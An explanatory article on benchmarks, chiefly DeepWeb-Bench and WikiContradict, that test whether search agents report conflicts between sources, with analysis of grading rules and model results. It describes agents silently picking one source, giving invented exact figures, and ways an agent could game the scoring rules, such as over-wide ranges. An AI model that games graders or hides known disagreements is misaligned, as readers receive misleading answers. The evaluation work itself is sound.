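# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents notice when sources disagree

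## Why a test would reward an agent for reporting disagreement

A search agent is a language model that runs searches, reads pages and writes an answer from what it found. Developers compare these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. A grader (a person, a rule or another language model) scores the agent's answers against the reference answers. Most benchmarks have one reference answer per question and give credit only for that answer. A smaller group, mostly from 2024 or later, contains questions on which public sources contradict one another, and some of these benchmarks give credit to an agent that reports the contradiction.

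The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026) puts U.S. goods imports from China in 2025 at $308.4 billion. Chinese customs put exports to the United States at $420.05 billion, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara's *China ends 2025 with a trade surplus of more than one trillion*. Both agencies are reputable, but their figures for roughly the same flow of goods differ by about $112 billion. In Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026), Hunter Clark and Gregory Simitian of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explain part of the gap by noting that American records understate imports from China and that high tariffs on Chinese goods give importers a motive to keep the recorded figure down.

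An agent could answer in at least three ways:

- "$308.4 billion."
- "The United States recorded $308.4 billion of imports, while China recorded $420.05 billion of exports. Part of the difference comes from underreporting on the American side, where tariffs are high."
- "Between $308 billion and $420 billion."

The single figure accurately reports the American count, but a reader who sees only that figure cannot know that another official count is more than a third higher. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "silent source choice", meaning that the agent reports one source's answer without saying that another source contradicts it. The range shows some doubt but hides who counted what, and a reader may settle on its midpoint of $364 billion, which neither agency reported. A reader who has both figures and knows why they differ can choose the count that suits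 the purpose. Someone estimating tariff revenue would probably want the American one.

The example depends on the two agencies being independent sources, meaning that neither took its figure from the other or from a common origin. They are independent because each compiles its own customs records. Ara does not count as a third source because its number comes from Chinese customs, and neither would a hundred more newspapers that repeated it. An agent could also abstain, or decline to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. Abstention suits a question about a sum that a company never disclosed, but it is poorly suited to the trade question, where the evidence supports two well-documented answers.

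### Conflict between sources and conflict with memory

The facts a language model learned in training can also contradict what it reads. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes this as a contradiction between the text in a model's prompt and the knowledge in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A common cause is that the facts have changed since the model was trained. The United States counted about $439 billion in imports from China in 2024, so a model with older training data may have learned that figure as the latest one and then find $308.4 billion on a web page. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "context-memory conflict" and calls a contradiction between two retrieved passages an "inter-context conflict."

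Conflict with memory and conflict between sources call for different experiments. To study conflict with memory, a researcher must first find out what is in the model's memory. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), for example, five models answered each candidate question five times without any evidence. The researchers then added a passage that contradicted the knowledge each model had shown. Conflict between sources needs no such preparation, because the American and Chinese trade figures disagree regardless of what is in the model's memory. The benchmarks that credit search agents for reporting disagreement test this kind of conflict.

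### What single-answer grading pays for

Suppose a benchmark's reference answer is one of the two trade figures, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent picks one, it has an even chance of matching the reference, so it earns 0.5 points on average. If it reports both, which is more informative, it gets 0 from a grader that accepts only a single value.

A lenient grader might sometimes accept an answer that gives both figures. Let *m* be the chance that the likelier figure matches the reference answer, and *a* the chance that the grader accepts an answer containing both. Reporting both raises the agent's expected score only if *a* is greater than *m*. If the two figures are equally likely to match, the grader must accept such answers more than half the time. If the agent is 80% sure which figure matches, the grader must accept them more than 80% of the time. Because *m* measures the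 chance of matching the reference answer rather than the chance of being true, an agent could raise its score by learning that benchmark makers who write in English tend to use American statistics, without learning anything about trade.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that binary grading rewards guessing. A binary grader awards only 1 or 0, and always awards 0 to abstentions such as "I don't know". Abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because an answer with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average. So a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that search does not remove the incentive,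 since binary grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

This result is about abstentions, so it does not directly cover an answer that reports both trade figures. It does apply when the grader treats such an answer like an abstention and gives 0 to any answer that does not commit to one figure. Whether a benchmark penalises disclosure therefore depends on its grading rule, and two benchmarks with the same questions can reward opposite behaviour.

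Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence exceeds *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An agent that considers the two trade figures equally likely to be right would then expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points from guessing, compared with 0 for saying "I don't know".

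This discourages blind guessing, but the agent now scores best by withholding two official figures and an explanation that the user would have wanted. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer. Giving credit for reporting disagreement adds the missing category, so the useful answer to the trade question scores at least as well as a lucky guess.

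The incentive matters beyond leaderboards because developers train models on rewards of the same form. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting only the questions it attempted, its PopQA accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% and its GPQA accuracy went up from 49.4% to 60.9%, though it gave somewhat fewer right answers overall.

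On its own, though, that reward would give full credit to a model that doubted everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the size of the reward for "I don't know" as adjustable, and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Similarly, if every question in a test is contested, an agent can earn credit for reporting disagreement just by claiming a dispute every time.

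### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. The Brier score measures the error in a stated probability as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the agent gave and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

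In the trade example, suppose again that each figure has an even chance of matching the reference answer. An agent that gives the American figure with certainty (*p* = 1) receives a penalty of 0 if the figure matches and 1 if it does not, for an average of 0.5. An agent that gives the same figure with 50% confidence receives (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if it matches and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it does not, for an average of 0.25. The certain agent's average penalty is twice as high, whereas right-or-wrong grading would have scored the two agents equally.

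The same is true at other odds. If the agent states probability *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, its average Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so it always does best by stating the honest probability. The second term reflects uncertainty that the agent can't remove by wording its answer differently, and it equals the 0.25 above at even odds.

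Kalai and colleagues suggest a version called behavioural calibration, in which the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage. The model gives the most useful answer for which its confidence exceeds the stated target, and an examiner checks its accuracy and error rates at different targets.

An agent can get a good Brier score while silently choosing one source over another. If it has an even chance of being right, "$308.4 billion, with 50% confidence" earns the best expected score. A reader of that answer learns that the agent is unsure, but not that China's customs office published a different number. The doubt might equally have come from a blurry PDF. The score also depends on which figure the benchmark's makers stored as the reference answer, because that determines *o*. When two counts are both defensible, the agent's probability of "being right" is therefore partly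 a forecast of which one the makers chose.

### From recalibration to labelled contradictions

Work on this problem began with systems much weaker than today's agents. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied question-answering models that read up to 100 passages from Wikipedia. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in some passages with a different one of the same type. In one example, they changed the year an American football team won its division from 1995 to 1936.

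When Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages containing the answer, the model still gave the original answer about twice as often as the substitute on one question set (52% against 25%), and almost four times as often on another (59% against 15%). They took this as a sign that the model was using its memory to choose between the two answers, so the two kinds of conflict are hard to separate in practice. The model's confidence hardly reflected the contradiction. On the first question set, its confidence in the original answer fell in only about half of the cases, whether they had altered a quarter of the passages or all of them.

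Chen and colleagues trained a separate program, a calibrator, to recognise conflicting evidence and abstain. After training on conflicts made by swapping answers, the calibrator was 98.6% accurate on more conflicts of that kind. Its accuracy was 13.6% on conflicts that arose because a question had two legitimate readings, and 28.6% on conflicts between the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia. It may have learned to spot traces of the swapping. Chen and colleagues called abstention a partial solution and left the comparison of rival answers to future work.

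Two datasets from 2024 use real contradictions instead of manufactured ones. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA from contentious yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and had two language models label the stance of every page, keeping only pages on which the labels agreed. One version of the data has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

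ConflictingQA labels each page by the side it takes, not by whether that side is correct. It measures a paragraph's win rate, which is the share of pairings with an opposing paragraph in which the model's answer takes its side. The models could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't report the dispute, and the benchmark in effect measures which source a model sides with when it doesn't mention the disagreement. Relevance to the question had a large effect, and an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. Scientific references had little or no effect.

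WikiContradict, by Hou and colleagues, grades answers on whether they report the conflict between sources. Wikipedia's editors tag passages that contradict each other, and Hou and colleagues checked these tags by hand, spending about half an hour on each. This produced 253 items, each with a question, two passages and two answers. In 36% of the items, the contradiction is implicit and takes some reasoning to find. For instance, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the number aboard and the number who died.

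A response gets full credit only if it gives both answers, indicates that they conflict, and shows no preference between them. One pair of passages disagrees on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and answering "two monks" counts as only partially correct. Forbidding a preference is reasonable when the two passages have equal standing in one encyclopedia, but it would penalise an agent that had good reason to trust one source more.

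In a hand-graded subset of 48 items, the five models that Hou and colleagues tested earned full credit on between 2.1% and 10.4% of items when simply asked the question. An instruction to take conflicting information into account raised Llama-3-70b, an open model from Meta, from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4 only from 6.3% to 10.4%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A further experiment is more relevant today. When the prompt asked directly for contradictions, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained them in around 88% of cases. Hou and colleagues then edited the passages so that they agreed, and asked again. GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the edited pairs as free of conflict and made up reasons for a contradiction in the rest. A test containing only contradictory pairs would have rewarded this habit.

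Later benchmarks label such cases separately. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes the right response depend on why the sources differ, and includes questions with no conflict. Xie and colleagues record whether a reference answer rests on consistent sources, divergent sources or a single source.

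## DeepWeb-Bench: how answers are labelled consistent, divergent or single

DeepWeb-Bench, which Xie and colleagues at Peking University published in May 2026, tests search agents on the kind of quantitative research an industry analyst does. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent fills in a table with eight entities (mostly companies) as rows and eight questions as columns, for 64 cells per task and 6,400 in total. Each cell has its own reference answer and a label showing whether public sources agree on that answer.

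One task compares eight Chinese makers of electric and hybrid cars, including BYD, XPeng and NIO. Another compares suppliers of AI chips. Some, such as Nvidia, sell chips to other companies, while Google and Amazon build them for their own use and typically don't disclose chip revenue. Xie and colleagues deliberately mix companies with different disclosure habits, so that some cells can be filled from public filings and others have no reliable source.

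The agent receives the list of companies, the questions and a specification of each quantity. It doesn't see the reference answers, the sources behind them or the agreement labels. For each cell it must give a precise value, a range with an estimation method, or "not available" with a reason, and it must cite the pages it used.

### The four families of questions

Every task has eight questions: one Retrieval, four Derivation, one Calibration and two Reasoning. Each question applies to eight companies, so the benchmark has 800 Retrieval cells, 3,200 Derivation cells, 800 Calibration cells and 1,600 Reasoning cells.

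A Retrieval question asks for a number that companies publish. In the car task, the number is each maker's latest annual deliveries of passenger vehicles. In the chip task, it is revenue from AI products. If a company doesn't publish that figure, the right answer is "not available", so a Retrieval question can also test whether an agent abstains.

Derivation questions require a calculation from several published numbers. One in the car task asks for gross profit per vehicle, so the agent has to find a maker's car revenue, multiply it by the gross margin of the car business and divide by deliveries. Another asks how many quarters each maker's cash will last, given the money it has raised and its cash flow.

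A Calibration question asks for something that the public evidence may not support. The car task asks whether public evidence supports a parts-cost breakdown for each maker's flagship model. If no authoritative source discloses the costs, the agent should answer "not available" or give a range that its sources can justify. This use of "calibration" is looser than the usual meaning, which is a match between confidence and accuracy. The answer format has no field for a probability, so a Brier score can't be computed.

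Reasoning questions add a scenario or a comparison that needs judgement. In the car task, the agent has to work out how a 2027 change to China's purchase tax would affect each carmaker's earnings per share, under two assumptions about how much of the cost the makers pass on to buyers.

### The record behind one cell

The other Reasoning question in the car task concerns the European Union's anti-subsidy tariff on Chinese electric cars, which took effect in its final form on 29 October 2024. It asks how much of each maker's earnings before interest and tax is exposed to the tariff. The record for BYD contains:

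- **Reference answer:** a range of 6% to 9% of group earnings, with a central estimate of about 7%.
- **Derivation:** 45,000 cars sold in the EU at about 250,000 yuan each bring in 11.25 billion yuan. BYD's tariff rate is 17%, which gives an exposure of about 1.91 billion yuan. Dividing by group earnings of about 26 billion yuan gives 7.3%.
- **Sources:** BYD's 2024 annual report, the European Commission's regulation, a report on Chinese carmakers in Europe by the research firm S&P Global Mobility, and a Reuters article on the final ruling.
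- **Agreement label:** consistent.
- **Scoring rule:** a tolerance of two percentage points around the central estimate, with full credit only if the derivation mentions the tariff rate.

Each source in a record also has a provenance level from T1 to T4 and a sentence explaining the choice. T1 covers regulatory filings and equivalent official disclosures, such as stock exchange announcements and the annual 10-K reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. T2 covers research firms and statistical bodies that publish their methods, such as IDC and the International Energy Agency. T3 covers reputable media and analysts at investment banks, and T4 covers blogs, forum posts and other sources that are hard to verify. In the tariff cell, the annual report and the regulation are T1, S&P Global Mobility is T2 and Reuters is T3.

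Across the 100 tasks, 61% of the source records are T1, 24% are T2 and 15% are T3 or lower. Reference answers rely on T1 or T2 evidence whenever it exists. Each figure takes the level of its best source, so one that appears in both a 10-K and a blog counts as T1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme favours places with strict disclosure laws and may disadvantage companies elsewhere.

DeepWeb-Bench also retrieved each page and recorded whether it supports the answer: yes, partial, no or unverifiable. This should catch a citation to a page that lacks the number. For divergent cells, a note records why the sources disagree.

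A consistent label doesn't guarantee that the reference answer is right. BYD's *Annual Report 2024* reports a shareholder profit of 40.3 billion yuan after interest and tax. Earnings before interest and tax are normally higher, yet the derivation uses 26 billion. Dividing the same exposure by 40.3 billion gives 4.7%, which is below the reference range. The reference answer therefore seems wrong even though its sources agree, unless Xie and colleagues define earnings unusually narrowly.

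### The labelling rule in numbers

Xie and colleagues assign the labels as follows:

- **Consistent:** independent sources agree within the cell's tolerance.
- **Divergent:** multiple public sources report conflicting values. The reference answer is then a range, or a single value with a note that reconciles the sources.
- **Single:** only one independent public source is available.

The default tolerance is 10% for ratios and sums of money, and two percentage points for percentages. Individual cells can have tighter limits.

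For example, XPENG (2025) reported 190,068 deliveries for 2024 and total revenue of 40.87 billion yuan, of which 35.83 billion came from vehicle sales. Dividing total revenue by deliveries gives about 215,000 yuan per vehicle, while using only vehicle sales revenue gives about 188,500. If two sources published these figures as the average price of an XPeng car, the 14% gap would make the cell divergent.

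The same two methods differ by only 9.5% for 2023, so that cell would be labelled consistent. The table shows the default tolerances applied to these and other pairs, with relative differences calculated as a percentage of the lower figure.

| Quantity | Two figures | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng revenue per vehicle, 2024 | 215,000 and 188,500 yuan | 14% | Divergent |
| XPeng revenue per vehicle, 2023 | 217,000 and 198,000 yuan | 9.5% | Consistent |
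| Change in XPeng revenue per vehicle, 2023 to 2024 | −0.7% and −4.7% | 4 points | Divergent |
| Goods trade from China to the United States, 2025 | $420.05 billion and $308.4 billion | 36% | Divergent |
| A company's profit margin (invented) | 1% and 3% | 2 points | Consistent |

The two XPeng methods differ in the same way in both years, but leaving out services made more difference in 2024 because XPeng's services revenue rose 89% that year, partly because of development work for Volkswagen. If an agent chose one method without telling the reader, the problem would be the same in both years, but only the 2024 cell would have a label that marks it.

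The two-point tolerance can be generous when percentages are small. In the invented example, one source reports three times the margin of the other and the cell still counts as consistent. Margins of 1% and −1% would also fall within two points, although one is a profit and the other a loss.

The published rule also leaves some borderline cases open. Figures of 100 and 110.5 differ by 10.5% of the smaller number but 9.5% of the larger, and Xie and colleagues don't specify which number the 10% is measured against. If three sources report 100, 108 and 116, each neighbouring pair agrees within 10% but the outer two don't, and the rule doesn't settle whether that cell is consistent.

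### Which disagreements survive a precise question

Many apparent conflicts between sources come from comparing different things. BYD reported revenue of 777.1 billion yuan for 2024 and 602.3 billion for 2023. An agent that found both figures without their dates would see a 29% disagreement. One XPeng announcement gives three compatible revenue figures: 16.11 billion yuan for the last quarter of 2024, 40.87 billion yuan for the whole year, and $5.60 billion for the same year.

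To prevent such mix-ups, each DeepWeb-Bench question has a metric specification that fixes the period, the unit, any assumptions and what the quantity means for each company. This rules out, for instance, mixing fiscal and calendar years, or comparing one company's revenue from a product with another's revenue from a whole division. If the specification is "revenue for the 2024 fiscal year, in yuan", only one of the BYD figures and one of the XPeng figures qualify.

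Sources can still disagree because two research firms estimate the same year's shipments by different methods, or because two authorities count the same flow separately, as the American and Chinese customs agencies do. Companies also revise their accounts. BYD's 2024 report marks its figures for 2020 to 2023 as restated, so an earlier report may give a different number for the same year.

Sources can also use different definitions where the specification doesn't settle on one, as in the divergent cell that Xie and colleagues work through. The question is how XPeng's average selling price changed over a year and what drove the change. Two authoritative sources report different prices because they define the segment differently, and the reference answer is a fall of between 3% and 8%. The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the question. If the specification had defined the price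 as vehicle sales revenue divided by deliveries, XPeng's accounts would have given a fall of 4.7% for 2024 and left little to dispute.

It still makes sense to label such a cell divergent, because real users rarely specify which definition they want. Someone who reads that XPeng's prices fell 4.7% may need to know that another common measure barely moved. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), which presents CSEG-Bench, also counts disagreements over definitions as substantive conflicts, alongside contradictory facts.

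DeepWeb-Bench gives the same label to sources that define a figure differently and sources that contradict each other about the same quantity. It separates them only in the note on the cause, though they call for different answers. When definitions differ, both figures can be right, and the agent can explain what each one measures. At most one source is right if they contradict each other about the same quantity, so the agent has to weigh the evidence or leave the matter open.

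### Why divergent cells cluster in Calibration questions

Xie and colleagues report that divergent cells are concentrated in Calibration questions, "where detecting source disagreement is part of the intended skill". They chose quantities with conflicting or missing evidence for this family, so the concentration reflects that choice and doesn't show that sources on the web disagree most about the kinds of facts these questions cover.

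The share of divergent cells in the whole benchmark can't be used to estimate how often public sources conflict. Domain experts picked subjects with uneven disclosure and included some companies because they disclose little. They also rejected questions that an agent could answer for most companies by just looking up a number. A random sample of questions that people ask search agents would have a different mix of labels.

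It is unclear how strongly divergent cells are concentrated in the Calibration family, because the paper does not count the labels by family and leaves the distribution to the benchmark's metadata release. "Concentrated" could mean that most divergent cells are Calibration cells, or only that the label is more common there. For example, suppose that 200 of the 800 Calibration cells and 280 of the other 5,600 were divergent. The rate would be 25% in Calibration and 5% elsewhere, but 58% of the divergent cells (280 of 480) would be outside the Calibration family.

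A question's family is different from the label on its answers. The paper lists all eight questions for two tasks, and in both, the Calibration question is mainly about missing evidence. In the car task, it asks about the cost of parts. In the chip task, it asks for the gross margin on each company's AI chips, and the reference answer is mostly "not available". Qualcomm, for example, doesn't report its Cloud AI 100 chip separately, and no authoritative research firm publishes an estimate of the margin. The worked example of a divergent cell, on XPeng's selling price, belongs to a Derivation question.

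A high Calibration score could therefore come largely from knowing when to answer "not available". An agent with that skill could still pick one of two conflicting figures without reporting the conflict. To measure how agents handle disagreement, an evaluator would have to pick out the divergent cells from all four families and score them separately.

The scheme also has no label for cells like Qualcomm's, where no source gives a usable answer. Its three labels cover sources that agree, sources that conflict and a single source. Xie and colleagues require an agreement label for every cell, so cells with no authoritative value must carry one of the three, but the published rule doesn't make clear which. An evaluator who used "single" to find answers that rest on one source might also pick up questions that no source answers.

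### Whether the sources were independent

The definitions of "consistent" and "single" both depend on the word "independent", but the construction protocol doesn't describe a test for independence. The record for each page includes whether it supports the answer, but has no field for where the page got its number.

In the tariff cell, the Reuters article on the final ruling presumably took BYD's 17% rate from the European Commission, so its agreement with the Commission's regulation adds no evidence about the rate. The two have the same evidence root, which is the original document or observation a claim comes from. S&P Global Mobility might provide a separate check on how many cars BYD sold in Europe, but that is a different input to the calculation. A single label for the whole cell can't show which inputs have independent support.

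The provenance levels don't solve the problem, because sources copy numbers from levels both above and below their own. Newspapers repeat company filings, and filings repeat research firms. Xie and colleagues describe T2 firms as routinely cited in primary filings. If a company's prospectus quotes IDC's estimate of a market's size, the prospectus (T1) and IDC's own report (T2) will agree because both give the same IDC estimate.

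Figures about a company's own business are especially likely to come from one original source. XPeng counted its own 190,068 deliveries, so under a strict reading of the rule the cell should be labelled single unless someone else also counted the cars, for instance from registrations. If the makers treated an analyst's note repeating XPeng's count as another independent source, they would have labelled the cell consistent. Unnoticed copying makes the evidence for an answer look stronger than it is.

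The definition of divergent requires only that multiple public sources report conflicting values, and doesn't mention whether those sources are independent. If a newspaper misquotes a filing, the two sources conflict, but there is no real dispute about the number. A careful agent would trace the figure to the filing and report the filing's value. Xie and colleagues do trace some numbers this way when assigning levels, so a figure that a blog copies from a 10-K takes the filing's level. They don't describe this as a way to count a cell's independent sources.

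A final audit checks five things before a task enters the benchmark:

- Every cited page is reachable or has a public archived copy.
- Every cell has a complete record, including an agreement label.
- The calculations are internally consistent.
- The task has the right mix of question families and not too many "not available" answers.
- The prompt doesn't reveal the answers, labels or scoring rules.

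The second check confirms that a label exists, but nothing on the list tests whether it is correct.

The paper's example of gross profit per vehicle also casts doubt on how well the third check worked. Xie and colleagues give BYD's car revenue as 602 billion yuan, its gross margin as 20.2% and its deliveries as 4.27 million. These figures work out to about 28,500 yuan per vehicle, but the reference answer is 38,200, with an accepted interval of 35,000 to 42,000.

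Xie and colleagues use this cell to illustrate an error by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan and supposedly got a result 34% below the reference answer. With the printed numbers, however, that method gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the accepted interval. The input of 602 billion yuan is also doubtful, because it matches BYD's group revenue for 2023, whereas BYD reported 617.4 billion yuan for cars and related products in 2024.

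The mistake may be only in the write-up, with correct numbers in the released data. If the data contain it too, an agent that does the calculation properly will lose credit. Either way, it could have been caught in a few seconds with a calculator. An error in the agreement labels caused by overlooking that two sources share an origin would be much easier to miss, because finding it can mean tracing each source back through several documents.

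## DeepWeb-Bench: how disagreement is scored and what nine models did

DeepWeb-Bench uses GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, as its grader. The grader compares each of an agent's 64 answers in a task with the reference answer and awards 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points. The task score is the average of these points, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks, expressed as a percentage.

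Xie and colleagues considered having a language model read a long report and give one mark for the whole task, but rejected the idea because such marks can vary noticeably from one grading model to another. Written rules for each cell are easier for a person to check, and they let readers work out what an agent has to do to earn credit where sources disagree.

### The default rules

The default rule for a cell depends on the type of reference answer:

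| Reference answer | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise value | A single number within the tolerance, with the right sign and direction | The right sign and direction but outside the tolerance, or within twice the tolerance with no derivation | Anything else |
| Range | A range that covers at least 80% of the reference range, with a derivation method | A range that covers 30% to 80%, or one with no derivation method | Anything else |
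| "Not available" | "Not available" with a one-sentence justification | A wide range around the plausible values, with an estimation method | Any precise value |

One question in the chip task illustrates the "not available" rule. It asks for Qualcomm's gross margin on its Cloud AI 100 chip, which no authoritative source discloses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available", gave a reason and scored 1. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with an estimation method and scored 0.5. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3%, cited a blog post and scored 0. The browsing logs show that all three had run similar searches and found similar sources, so the scores differed because of how each model handled the missing evidence. Xie and colleagues call Qwen's error "hallucinated precision", meaning an exact value where the reference answer is a range or "not available".

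If the grader takes the rule for precise values literally, any revenue figure, however inaccurate, would earn at least half a point, because revenue is always positive and the figure would have the right sign. The grader probably applies a stricter standard. Xie and colleagues explain that GPT-5.5 earned half a point for its estimate of BYD's gross profit per vehicle partly by noting that the order of magnitude was right, which the printed rule doesn't require.

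### The rule for conflict cells

Individual cells can have their own rules, stricter than the default. In what Xie and colleagues call cross-source conflict cells, the agent's answer must either fall inside the reference range or explicitly flag the divergence and cite a cause.

Under the second option, the agent has to explain why the sources disagree, not just say that they do. It doesn't have to give both figures, though, and a stock explanation such as "the sources use different definitions" would fit many disputes.

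The first option lets an agent pass a conflict cell without noticing the conflict. The agent can open one page, give a range around the number it finds there, and land inside the reference range without learning that a second source exists.

It isn't clear how many cells this rule covers. "Cross-source conflict identification" is one of the benchmark's question types, so the rule may apply only to questions of that type and not to every cell with a divergent label. Some divergent cells also have a single reference value, with a note that reconciles the sources, so there is no range for an answer to fall inside. If DeepWeb-Bench had stored the American figure of $308.4 billion as the reference answer to the trade question, an agent that copied it from the first page it opened would get full credit under the rule for precise values.

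### Scoring the XPeng cell

The reference answer for the change in XPeng's average selling price is −8% to −3%, a range of 5 percentage points. An answer needs to cover 4 of those points for full credit and at least 1.5 for half credit.

A single figure of −5% lies inside the reference range but scores 0, because the default rule treats it as a range of zero width that covers none of the reference range. The range −6% to −4% covers 2 percentage points, or 40% of the reference range, and scores 0.5. The range −7% to −3% covers 4 points, or 80%, and scores 1 if the agent gives a derivation method.

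The published rule scores an answer by how much of the reference range it covers, with no penalty for width. A range of −50% to +50% covers the whole reference range, so it also scores 1, even though it leaves open whether prices halved or rose by half. A language model grader might give it a lower score, but that would depart from the rule.

The effect of the conflict rule depends on how it combines with the default. It could add a condition to the range rule, as "tighten" suggests, or replace the range rule. The table compares the possibilities, assuming every range comes with a derivation method.

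| Answer | Range rule only | Range rule plus conflict rule | Conflict rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| −6% to −4% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass |
| −7% to −3% | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| −50% to +50% | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| −50% to +50%, noting that sources define the price differently | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| −4.7% to −0.7%, noting that sources define the price differently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass |

The last row shows what a careful agent might submit if it calculated the change for 2024 from XPeng's own accounts, once with vehicle sales revenue and once with total revenue. The agent has found and explained a real disagreement, but its answer gets only half credit under the range rule because its range covers 1.7 of the 5 points. The answer of −7% to −3% gets full credit in every column without mentioning a disagreement.

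Dividing the overlap by the full span the two ranges cover together could fix the width problem. The range −7% to −3% would keep its 80% score, while −50% to +50% would drop to 5%. But an agent could still get full credit without disclosing the conflict.

### What MiniMax M2.7 did

MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model, scored 0 on the XPeng cell. Its trajectory, the full record of its searches, pages and answer, shows that it retrieved both authoritative sources. It then gave the higher value as a single precise number and didn't mention the other. Xie and colleagues use the case to illustrate silent source choice.

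DeepWeb-Bench describes this as a failure to turn a "detected disagreement" into a suitably cautious answer. The trajectory shows that MiniMax had both pages, but not that it detected the disagreement. It may have noticed the conflict and left it out of its answer, or it may never have compared the two numbers.

Research on the internals of language models suggests that the final answer is a poor guide to whether a model has noticed that its sources disagree. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two contradictory documents and found an internal signal that tracked which one the answer would use. A model could commit to one document internally while its answer gave no sign of the conflict. Steering the model's internal state towards disclosure closed only part of this gap.

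Xie and colleagues attribute MiniMax's zero to the range rule, under which any single number scores 0, so the zero also doesn't measure MiniMax's failure to mention the disagreement. Another agent could describe both sources, argue that one definition is better and give that source's figure as its answer. This is adjudication, which means weighing conflicting sources and stating which is better supported, and why. That answer would be far more useful to a reader than MiniMax's, but it would also score 0, so a person has to read the answers to tell them apart.

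### What the agents were told

The prompt instructs each agent to avoid false precision and to say so if it can't verify a number from an authoritative source. The shared instructions don't cover what to do when two authoritative sources disagree, so unless the question raises disagreement, an agent isn't told that it matters.

The output form has no field for conflict either. Each answer has fields for the value, unit, answer type, two ends of a range, derivation and source addresses. An agent can describe a disagreement only in the derivation, a text field meant for step-by-step reasoning. It can also enter two conflicting figures as the ends of a range, but the range looks the same as one that expresses uncertainty in a single estimate.

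Both omissions probably make disclosure less common. In Hou and colleagues' test, an instruction to take conflicting information into account had a large effect on Llama-3-70b but only a small one on GPT-4. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested conflicts between an agent's memory and its procedural skills, provides a more extreme case of a missing field. In 876 of the 887 runs where the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, the tool call was its entire output. Across all 1,383 runs, 89.0% disclosed nothing about the conflict.

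DeepWeb-Bench is less restrictive, since its agents can always note a disagreement in the derivation field. But an agent may leave one out because it judged that nobody asked for it. The benchmark measures what agents volunteer under these instructions, so an agent that scores badly might still disclose disagreements readily if a user asked.

### Results for nine models

Xie and colleagues tested nine models that were available by spring 2026. Each agent could search the web and read pages and PDF files. It had up to 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task, and any cell still empty at the end scored 0. Of the 900 combinations of model and task, 874 produced valid responses, and the averages leave out the other 26.

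All figures in the table are percentages, except in the column "Calibration minus overall", which is in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Calibration | Calibration minus overall | Retrieval | Reasoning | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.37 | 34.16 | +0.79 | 37.84 | 32.38 | 32.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.84 | 31.14 | −0.70 | 36.52 | 31.59 | 30.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.68 | 29.77 | +1.09 | 32.89 | 27.94 | 27.73 |
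| GLM 5.1 | 28.18 | 29.56 | +1.38 | 34.19 | 26.70 | 27.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.97 | 28.89 | +0.92 | 33.80 | 26.80 | 26.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.73 | 28.39 | +0.66 | 33.72 | 26.37 | 26.77 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 26.54 | 27.00 | +0.46 | 32.25 | 25.84 | 25.34 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 24.06 | 24.69 | +0.63 | 28.56 | 23.70 | 22.94 |
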